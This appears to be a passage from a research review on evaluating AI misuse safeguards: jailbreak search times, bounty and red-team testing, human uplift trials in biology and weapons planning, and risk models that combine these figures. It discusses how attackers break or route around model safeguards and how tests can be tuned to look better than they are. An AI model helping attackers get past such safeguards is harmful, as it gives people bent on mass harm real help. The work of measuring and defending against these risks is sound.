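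Judging how exposed a model is requires knowing both how long attackers take to find a jailbreak and how long the developer takes to notice and fix it. Suppose one attacker needs a working day to find a jailbreak, about as long as AISI's expert needed for the stronger model, and the developer takes five days to respond. If the attacker starts a new search after every fix, they would have a working jailbreak on five days out of six. If each search took 100 days, they would have one less than 5% of the time.

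### When old results stop being valid

A new technique can make an earlier test result obsolete. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test of hacking ability in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. That result reflected what the test's designers knew how to get out of the model. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

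Safeguard tests have the same weakness. A developer could measure an average search time of 500 hours, and the next day somebody could publish a method that takes ten minutes. The measurement would still accurately reflect how hard the search had been without the new method, but it would no longer describe the risk.

Developers can also tune their safeguards to the test. FAR.AI gave the companies its unredacted results before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. This was responsible, but a company could block those attacks and little else. Its score would then improve much more than its security, as with the heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats without saving lives.

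One way to detect this is to keep some attacks out of training. OpenAI trains its models on jailbreaks that other models generate, so GPT-6 Astra might have learned to recognise those models' style. Half the prompts in the static tests therefore came from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts. Even if every failure was on the unfamiliar half, it refused about 94.6% of that half, so memorisation can't explain much of the result. The same calculation gives a refusal rate of at least 83% on the unfamiliar cyber prompts.

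This is good evidence against the crudest kind of tuning. But OpenAI also built the second attacker, and an outsider might try an attack that neither of OpenAI's attackers would.

### Repeated tests, outside testers and stopping rules

Developers can keep test results current by continuing to test. The AI Security Institute advises developers to plan regular reassessments before release, because new jailbreaks will appear. OpenAI tests each new model against the jailbreaks it has already found, and it found no significant loss of resistance to them in GPT-6 Astra. These tests can show that a safeguard has got worse but can't reveal a new weakness, so OpenAI also searches for new jailbreaks.

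A permanent bounty is another form of continuous testing. If a $25,000 reward for a universal jailbreak goes unclaimed for a year, and many skilled people know about it, finding one probably costs more than $25,000. This inference fails if finders can sell the jailbreak for more elsewhere, or if the rules put good attackers off. A developer should also publish how many people took part and roughly how long they spent, because an unclaimed reward is evidence only if people tried to win it.

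Outside testers help because a developer's own staff may stop looking too soon, or may share the blind spots of the colleagues who built the safeguard. But GPT-6 Astra's tests showed that outsiders can do worse if they have less access. The best arrangement is probably to use outside testers who have the same access as the developer's own team but don't depend on the developer for their income. FAR.AI chose its own attacks and published an unflattering comparison, but it had only the access of an ordinary customer. The companies that OpenAI hired had more access, but they work for OpenAI repeatedly and presumably hope to be hired again.

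Both kinds of tester should say in advance when they will stop. Suppose a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests, and the developer will release the model if the filter catches all 20 planted cases in a test. The filter has a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the developer can repeat the test with new cases up to ten times and report only the best result, the same filter's chance of passing rises to 73%.

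A published stopping rule prevents this. It could commit the developer to running 300 planted cases, or 1,000 hours of attacks by people with stated skills, and to publishing the result whatever it is. FAR.AI did something close to this by planning the same 1,500 combinations for every model, with the same threshold for success. A rule can also be flexible, as long as the decision to stop doesn't depend on whether the developer likes the result. For example, AISI has released a tool that continues an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they have become precise or stable.

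Tests run before a fix are weaker evidence about the fixed version than tests run after it. If a developer patches a jailbreak found in hour 400 and testers find no others in the next 600 hours, the developer shouldn't report one success in 1,000 hours.

Even a well-run test of this kind ends when the model gives a forbidden answer, which may be wrong. FAR.AI checked whether responses were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, which would give developers some extra protection. But FAR.AI cites newer work in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, and AISI found that the universal jailbreaks it discovered gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Even an accurate answer may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, and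 attacking the filter can't show whether it would help them.

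## Trials of how much AI helps people do harmful tasks

Uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with an AI system than without it. In an uplift trial, researchers give some volunteers the AI system and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how the two groups do on the same task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence doesn't always support.

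### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first choose a stand-in task that needs many of the same skills as the harmful one but is safe to attempt. They then randomly assign volunteers to groups, so that on average the groups differ only in their tools. Graders score the work without knowing which group each volunteer was in, because a grader who expects AI to help might mark AI users more generously.

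Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, took particular care to hide from the scorers which group each sample came from. A research group called Active Site ran the trial in a laboratory. Participants handed in samples under code names, two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected them, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing them. The participants knew which tools they had, because there is no placebo for a chatbot.

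### Differences, ratios and the effect of a safeguard

Researchers can express uplift as a difference between the two groups' success rates or as a ratio, and the two can give opposite impressions.

| Task | Success with ordinary tools | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 |
| Easier | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 1.75 |

If 1,000 people attempted each task, the AI would add 300 successes on the easier task and 30 on the hard one, even though it looks more dangerous on the hard task when measured by ratio.

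In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer the ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring systems. If nobody succeeds with ordinary tools, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat this as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible. In a small trial, an infinite ratio could easily be due to chance. If 5% of people can do a task with ordinary tools, a control group of ten has a 60% chance of containing no successes, and a single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite.

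Differences are more convenient for measuring safeguards:

uplift without safeguards = success with the unprotected model − success with ordinary tools

uplift with safeguards = success with the protected model − success with ordinary tools

safeguard effect = uplift without safeguards − uplift with safeguards

Suppose 10% of people succeed with ordinary tools, 30% with an unprotected model and 14% with a protected one. The uplift is 20 percentage points from the unprotected model and 4 from the protected one, so the safeguard removes 16 points, or four fifths of the uplift. The developer could calculate the 16-point reduction without the ordinary-tools rate, but would need that rate to know that 4 points of uplift remain.

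Most trials measure only the first of these three quantities. A developer can use it to judge whether a model needs safeguards, but not whether the safeguards work.

### Written plans and computer tasks

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people.

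*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the results alongside those of other trials. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The list gives no margins of error for these ratios, and they would be wide with groups this small. A plan that scores 2.53 times as high also isn't necessarily 2.53 times as likely to work. Anthropic nonetheless decided that, based on its tests, it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would seriously help people with basic scientific training, and it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

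In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models got just over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The novices with AI models did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

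Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That number is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. The share of right answers rose by 12 percentage points, to about three and a half times the share without AI. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the results for the written and multiple-choice questions come from only ten of the participants.

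In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, again without safeguards. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for producing a virus. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

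An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, so the newer Opus appeared to help less. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which might explain the gap. Chance might also explain it, since each group had ten people.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for eight weeks. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

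The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

This surprised most of the people who had made predictions. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. They overestimated both what novices could do without AI and how much the AI would add.

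The AI group did better on some smaller measures. On the core task that most people completed, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

### Why paper and laboratory results differ

Trials that grade written plans give points for each good part, while laboratory trials require a procedure that works from beginning to end. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, even the best written protocol contained two critical failures. If the graders had counted only protocols that would have worked, nobody would have passed and the trial would have shown no uplift from the model.

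If Hong and colleagues had given points for partial progress, their results would have looked more like those of the written trials. They tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. For each task, their statistical model gave a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further.

Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Mistakes also set people back further in a laboratory. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right materials. An expert might have noticed the errors, but a novice could lose days to them.

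Participants who used the models more did no better on the task that most people managed, which is some evidence that more use alone would not have been enough for novices. They may still not have used the models well, since two in five never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong.

A trial can also miss uplift because the task is too easy. A 2024 Anthropic laboratory pilot with eight people found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The materials given to the control group can also hide uplift. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, both groups received the scientific paper that contained the key method, and the internet group scored slightly higher than the AI group (58% to 53%).

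For reasons like these, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratories. A 2.5-fold gain in a plan's score and a 0.79 ratio of finished procedures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The laboratory figure is closer to what a safeguard is meant to prevent, but much less precise.

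### When only a few people finish

Laboratory trials are imprecise partly because success is rare, the same problem that makes catastrophes hard to count. If 5% of novices can finish a task, a group of 75 will produce about four successes on average, but the number will vary by chance, falling between two and six in about four out of five trials. A model could therefore double the true success rate without the trial showing any effect.

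Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have been enough at those rates. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would require about 430 people per group.

The trial was large enough to detect bigger effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest uplift that would be worrying, such as a fivefold increase, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If 5% succeed without AI, that takes roughly 76 people per group, almost exactly the size of Active Site's trial. The trial's confidence interval ends at 2.62, so it is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't multiply novices' success on these tasks by five, but weak evidence about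 whether they doubled it.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI would make people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Success at single tasks is also a substitute measure for finishing the sequence, just as steady heartbeats were for survival in the heart-drug trial.

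Measuring a safeguard's effect would be even harder. Suppose an unprotected model raises the success rate from 5% to 10%, and a safeguard removes half of that uplift. Detecting the difference between 10% and 7.5% takes about 2,000 people in each group.

### Few trials test the safeguard itself

| Trial | Ordinary tools | Unprotected model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons-acquisition plans | Yes | Yes | No |
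| Anthropic, Mythos Preview protocols | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | Yes | Yes, before new safeguards | Yes, in a follow-up |

Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on and report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with them. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because they had no comparison group using models without safeguards. Some of the questions also came from a virology test that leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so even a well-designed filter might have let them through.

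Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, came closest to measuring a safeguard effect. They asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. One group used a search engine, a second group used an unreleased AI model, and a third group made a plan without the model and then revised it with the model on another day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which tools each person had used.

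An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model on examples of the kind of help that had caused the problem and updated its content filters. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

The safeguards therefore probably removed some uplift, but a pass doesn't show how much. A gain that fell from 11% of the scale to 9% would pass, as would one that fell to zero. Gupta and colleagues also made the threshold for declaring a danger stricter by correcting for the number of measures they tested, which guards against false alarms but makes real uplift easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend putting more weight on catching real uplift, since overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a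 false alarm.

A trial with a protected group would also have to let its members try to get round the safeguard, as real attackers would. If they gave up at the first refusal, the safeguard would look more effective than it is.

Researchers can test safeguards without human participants at much lower cost. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, compared how often AI systems blocked risky biology questions and harmless ones on the same topics. Two of six set-ups passed the study's main test, but in both cases this was because of the underlying model's own refusals. The extra filters added nothing or made the system slightly worse at separating risky questions from harmless ones. This kind of comparison can show which layer of protection is effective, but Mahato makes no claim about what people could do with the answers or about biological risk.

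### Measuring people and AI together

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the usual safety tests leave out the person using the model. Benchmarks score the model alone, expert reviewers judge its answers without trying to use them, and hired attackers stop once they have extracted something forbidden. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to include people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Active Site's results support their argument, since models that outscored experts on written biology tests did not help more novices complete the laboratory work.

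The AI-alone group is useful because volunteers may not use a model as well as they could. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone scored 49% on a molecular biology test, while novices with AI scored 25%. An attacker who copied the model's answers would have done better than the average volunteer. The clearest exception was a set of very hard general questions on which novices with AI beat the models, but a few participants had found some of those questions online.

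On written tasks, a trial with people can understate what a model makes possible. In a laboratory trial, the AI can't do the physical work itself, so researchers can't check the result against how well the AI does alone, and the person's skill matters much more.

### What the volunteers and tasks leave out

Stand-in tasks are usually easier in some ways than the harmful tasks they represent. Active Site's participants were given a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to find equipment and materials without attracting attention. The participants also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones. That would help, but nobody can ethically test whether it predicts performance on the harmful task itself.

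Volunteers also lack an attacker's motives. Active Site paid its participants by the hour and prohibited them from studying the tasks at home, while someone set on mass murder might work every night for a year. But most participants were undergraduates, half of them from fields related to biology, and they may have been more capable than the typical would-be attacker. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, says it isn't yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

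The same article says the trial covered only one threat, a novice in a laboratory. Specialists would probably gain less from AI in relative terms, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that a small improvement could matter more when the user already has trained staff and good facilities. Trials with expert teams would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

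The most common criticism of these trials is that their results are soon out of date. Four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The METR article proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than the cost of one leading biology benchmark, and most of that was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. The plan depends on developers being able to strengthen safeguards after release if a trial shows that a model gives too much help with harmful tasks, which isn't possible once people have downloaded an open model.

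Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting the uplift of new models from their scores. Only about a dozen trials are available so far, and most are small and use different tasks. The largest laboratory trial found much less uplift than people had expected from benchmarks.

Developers do test newer models, but with weaker designs. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 allows the company to skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier. In one exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise had no group working without the model, so it couldn't test this belief. Over the weeks of Active Site's trial, people without AI grew more confident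 that it would have helped them, while people with AI grew less confident that it had.

The newest trial compares two open models released in 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes giving 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used the company's model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points out of 100 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that user, the difference would shrink from 6.2 points to about 0.7.

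Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial couldn't measure uplift directly because it had no group using only ordinary tools, but the zeros suggest that most novices got little from either model. The one score of 56 is harder to dismiss, because catastrophic misuse would come from the rare person who succeeds. One such score among ten people is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

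Beam's lower score might also reflect its refusals. It refused 65% of high-risk requests on a separate biology test, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. The two models scored similarly on virology knowledge. If refusals explain the gap, it may disappear for anyone who downloads Beam and removes its refusals.

Even with a precise measurement of uplift, estimating the likelihood of an attack requires a risk model that also covers how many people try and what else might stop them. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future version of Active Site's trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

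## Combining the evidence into an estimate of risk

Uplift trials and tests of filters each measure one link between an AI model and an attack. To estimate the risk of the attack itself, someone has to combine these links with several that nobody has measured. The simplest risk model has two inputs:

expected events a year = attempts a year × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to carry out a catastrophic attack. Each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding unaided and a 0.5% chance with an unprotected AI model. Without AI, the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. If all ten groups use the unprotected model, the expected number is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. The model therefore adds 0.04 expected attacks a year.

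The developer then introduces a safeguard that denies help to nine of the ten groups. Those nine carry on unaided:

9 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.005 = 0.014

The safeguard has removed 0.036 of the added 0.04 events, or 90%. This 90% is a share of attackers, not of requests. A filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests might still let almost every attacker get help if attackers can reword a request and try again.

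With 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the safeguard would still remove 90% of the added risk, but the expected rate would be 0.14 events a year, or about one every seven years. A developer can therefore estimate what share of the added risk its safeguard removes without knowing how many attackers there are, but it needs that number to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Attackers who switch models

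Now suppose that half of the groups denied help switch to another company's unprotected model. On average 4.5 groups work unaided and 5.5 have AI help:

4.5 × 0.001 + 5.5 × 0.005 = 0.032

The safeguard now removes only 0.018 of the added 0.04 events, or 45%. It still turns away nine in ten groups, so the developer could not see the difference in its own logs.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* found that the cost of breaking leading models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold, so attackers can often switch to a model that is easier to break. It is harder to know how many would. At least one operator has switched, sending sensitive biology questions to more permissive models after Anthropic banned its accounts. The other model may also be less capable. If it raised the chance of success only to 0.3%, the total would be 0.023 events a year and the safeguard would remove about two thirds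 of the added risk.

Displacement also makes it hard to say how much risk each company is responsible for. Suppose two companies offer equally capable unprotected models. If either company withdrew its model, all ten groups would use the other one, and the rate would stay at 0.05 events a year. Each company could truthfully say that its model adds nothing to the risk, although together they add 0.04 events a year.

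Some companies have reserved the right to reason this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found "marginal risk" clauses in the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it might lower its requirements if a rival built a similarly dangerous model with weaker protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

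### From hours of testing to a risk estimate

In the worked example, a group either gets the model's help or doesn't. Clymer and colleagues instead describe a developer that measures how much its safeguards slow attackers. The developer uses the result in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The case covers novices who spend more than two weeks on an attack. The developer first has to turn a vague label such as "high risk" into a number, for example expected deaths per year.

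Specialists in the type of attack write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would need the model to answer. Hired testers then try to get the model to answer them, in any order. The developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour of work, and scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds hours to their total time. A second team finds out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

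The uplift model converts these hours into a chance of success. It assumes that safeguards cost attackers time and have no other effect. Suppose an attacker needs 20 days to make 100 requests and do the work that goes with them, and another 30 days to get around the safeguards. After 50 days, the attacker has the same chance of success as someone with an unprotected model has after 20. Clymer and colleagues write this as

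p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where r is the number of requests, Q is the number an attacker makes per day, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards. The chance of success is p_pre with the unprotected model and p_post with the protected one.

How much safeguards reduce risk depends on how long attackers persist. Suppose that with an unprotected model the chance of success is 0.1% after six weeks, 0.4% after three months and 1% after six months. If half of attackers give up after three months and half after six, their average chance of success is 0.7%. If safeguards double the time everything takes, the first half make only six weeks' progress before giving up and the second half make three months', so the average falls to 0.25%. The developer multiplies this average by the number of attempts and the damage per successful attack, then subtracts the risk that would exist without its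 model.

If safeguards are strong enough, the equation gives an estimate below the risk without any AI, because it assumes that attackers keep making the same requests however long the answers take. Real attackers would give up on the AI and work without it, so the developer shouldn't let the estimate fall below the risk without AI.

After release, the testers continue their work and search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would. The developer keeps feeding their results into the uplift model to update its estimate of the risk. If the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

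Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month was short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers needed time to use the extra help. They chose the numbers for illustration, and they acknowledge that the approach wouldn't work for attacks that take only days. The running estimate would also miss a jailbreak that attackers had found and kept secret.

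The finished safety case makes three main claims: the AI model can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices with this kind of attack; the safeguards and the one-month rule keep that risk below the limit; and the developer will keep the safeguards in place. Tests support some of the underlying claims, but only expert assessment supports the claims that the test requests are representative and that the uplift model's inputs are cautious. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The AI Security Institute, which helped to develop the safety case, presents it as one possible approach. A developer could instead argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or that society can withstand the misuse.

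### Turning scenarios and benchmarks into numbers

Clymer and colleagues' method needs an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed. One way to get it is to break the attack into steps and estimate the chance of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. The figures in the worked example could come from three steps:

| Step | Unaided | With an unprotected model |
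|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% | 100% |
| Laboratory work | 10% | 25% |
| Carrying out the attack | 2% | 2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Anterola and colleagues, who use this method in their July 2026 paper on common danger thresholds, suggest that AI help with planning may not raise the overall chance of a biological attack much while the physical steps remain difficult. This is true of the absolute chance, which can't exceed 2% in the table, but the AI still makes success five times as likely without helping with the hardest step.

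Some steps can be completed in more than one way. If an attacker has two independent ways to carry out the attack, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is almost 4%. A risk model that included only one would understate the risk by about half.

For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues tried to put numbers on the whole calculation. They divided it into ten kinds of attack, from phishing to disrupting critical infrastructure, and for each one multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. For break-ins at large companies, they took the chance of success from a benchmark in which an AI agent has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten tries, so they used 60%. They assumed that AI would add 5,000 attempts a year to an existing 50,000, and that each success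 would cost $4 million:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm came to $67.9 billion a year if the model was publicly available without special safeguards.

The benchmark score is weak evidence about real attacks. Six successes in ten tries are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and an earlier evaluation of the same model had found three in ten. The score also makes little difference to the total. If the model had failed every time, the estimate would still have been $49.9 billion, because most of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and ordinary malware, for which Anterola and colleagues chose the figures themselves.

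The assumed effect of safeguards matters far more. In their calculation, filters reduce the added harm to $39.3 billion, and limiting the model to vetted customers reduces it to $0.32 billion. They call the numbers behind these reductions "uncited author priors", meaning starting assumptions rather than measurements.

The calculation is more useful in reverse. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5% of the added harm that would occur without them, and an auditor could try to test whether they do. That percentage depends on the total cost of cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues put the total at $500 billion a year, but it could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the required reduction between about 93% and more than 99%.

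Annual totals also don't distinguish a million small frauds from one disaster that costs the same. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. This would be the better measure for catastrophic misuse, where the concern is a single very large event.

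### Where the inputs come from

Each of the five inputs in the worked example needs a different kind of evidence.

| Input | Value | What can be measured | What experts have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | Known precursors, from police and intelligence records | How many attempts nobody noticed, and how many to expect |
| Success unaided | 0.1% | Results of control groups in uplift trials | Steps that are too dangerous to include in a trial |
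| Success with an unprotected model | 0.5% | Results of AI groups in uplift trials | The same steps, and the effect of newer models |
| Share denied help | 90% | Results of planted cases and hired attackers | Whether real attackers resemble the testers |
| Share of those denied who switch | 50% | Strength of other models' safeguards | Whether attackers would find and use those models |

Counts of bans and referrals don't directly measure any of these inputs. The years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release give only an upper limit on the final result, far above every figure in the example.

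The number of attempts is the hardest input to estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk that a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six inputs: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make the virus, what share could overcome the practical obstacles, what share would try in a given year, how likely an epidemic would be, and how many people it would kill.

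Uplift trials can help estimate how many people could make a virus, but not how many would want to. Righetti compared several sources to estimate how often science graduates would try. Past cases of terrorists pursuing biological weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Attempts to assassinate American presidents, which Righetti used as a rough comparison, suggested about 0.1. The biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters Righetti surveyed gave answers from 0.01 to 100. Righetti settled on 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

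Public records probably miss many attempts. They show only about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a quiet decade may be a poor guide to the next one. Government agencies could probably make better estimates, because they know about plots that never became public.

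AI might also change the number of attempts. Righetti assumed that science graduates would be twice as likely to try if AI made success more likely. If the same effect raised the number of groups in the worked example from 10 to 20, the expected number of events a year with the unprotected model would rise from 0.05 to 0.1. The earlier calculation would then underestimate how much harm a safeguard prevents if it keeps those extra groups from trying.

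Righetti estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI reached certain levels of capability and nobody added safeguards. The 90% range for the 1.0% estimate was 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates for the same two risks were 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is only modest support, because they had seen Righetti's analysis before giving their own estimates.

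Experts can also estimate the final probability directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports 46 experts' estimates of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In that scenario, it fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove almost 90% of the added risk, but their answers don't show how much the AI safeguards would contribute on their own.

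Experts' judgments about biology and AI have been wrong in both directions. Before Active Site's laboratory trial, virologists' median forecast was that 30% of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 40% with it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Fewer than 7% of either group did. Forecasters with good track records but no special knowledge of virology came much closer, at 8% and 16%. But in the institute's other survey, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

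### The dispute over false precision

The main objection to these models is that they turn a series of guesses into a number that looks precise. Suppose a model multiplies five inputs, and each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all five were too high or all five too low by that much, the result would be wrong by a factor of 243. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but the result could still easily be wrong by a factor of 12. If the estimate were 0.03 events a year, the true rate could then be anywhere from one event every three years to one every 390.

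People who disagree about the inputs will also disagree about the result. Righetti cites Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. A company that wants to release a product could choose inputs that give a low estimate. Lowering the assumed number of attempts from ten to two would cut its estimate by 80%, and nobody could prove the lower number wrong.

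The final number also can't be checked against what happens. Anterola and colleagues concede this about biological attacks, where there are no comparable past events to test a model on. Even in the worked example, where switching raises the rate from 0.014 to 0.032, getting strong evidence (a likelihood ratio of 20) for the lower rate would take about 166 years without a catastrophe.

Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model. A developer that releases an AI system has decided that the risk is acceptable, so it has made some guess about these quantities, even if it never wrote the guess down. Writing it down lets others challenge it. Righetti, for example, published an online calculator in which readers can change the inputs.

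A risk model can also show which improvement or measurement would matter most. When half of the groups denied help switch to another AI model, raising the share denied from 90% to 99% lowers the expected rate only from 0.032 to 0.030. Halving the share who switch instead lowers it to 0.023. A developer in this position would learn more by studying what blocked users do next than by measuring its filter more precisely.

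Some inputs to a risk estimate can be checked even though the estimate itself can't. Active Site's trial tested one input, novices' skill in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked 65 of its forecasters to reconsider the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small given how surprising the trial's results were, perhaps because laboratory skill is only one of several factors in the risk.

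The critics are right that an estimate such as "one catastrophe every 71 years" deserves little trust. Comparisons between estimates are more reliable, because an input error that affects both equally cancels out. In the worked example, the estimated reduction in risk is 90% without switching and 45% with it, whether there are two attempts a year or 200.

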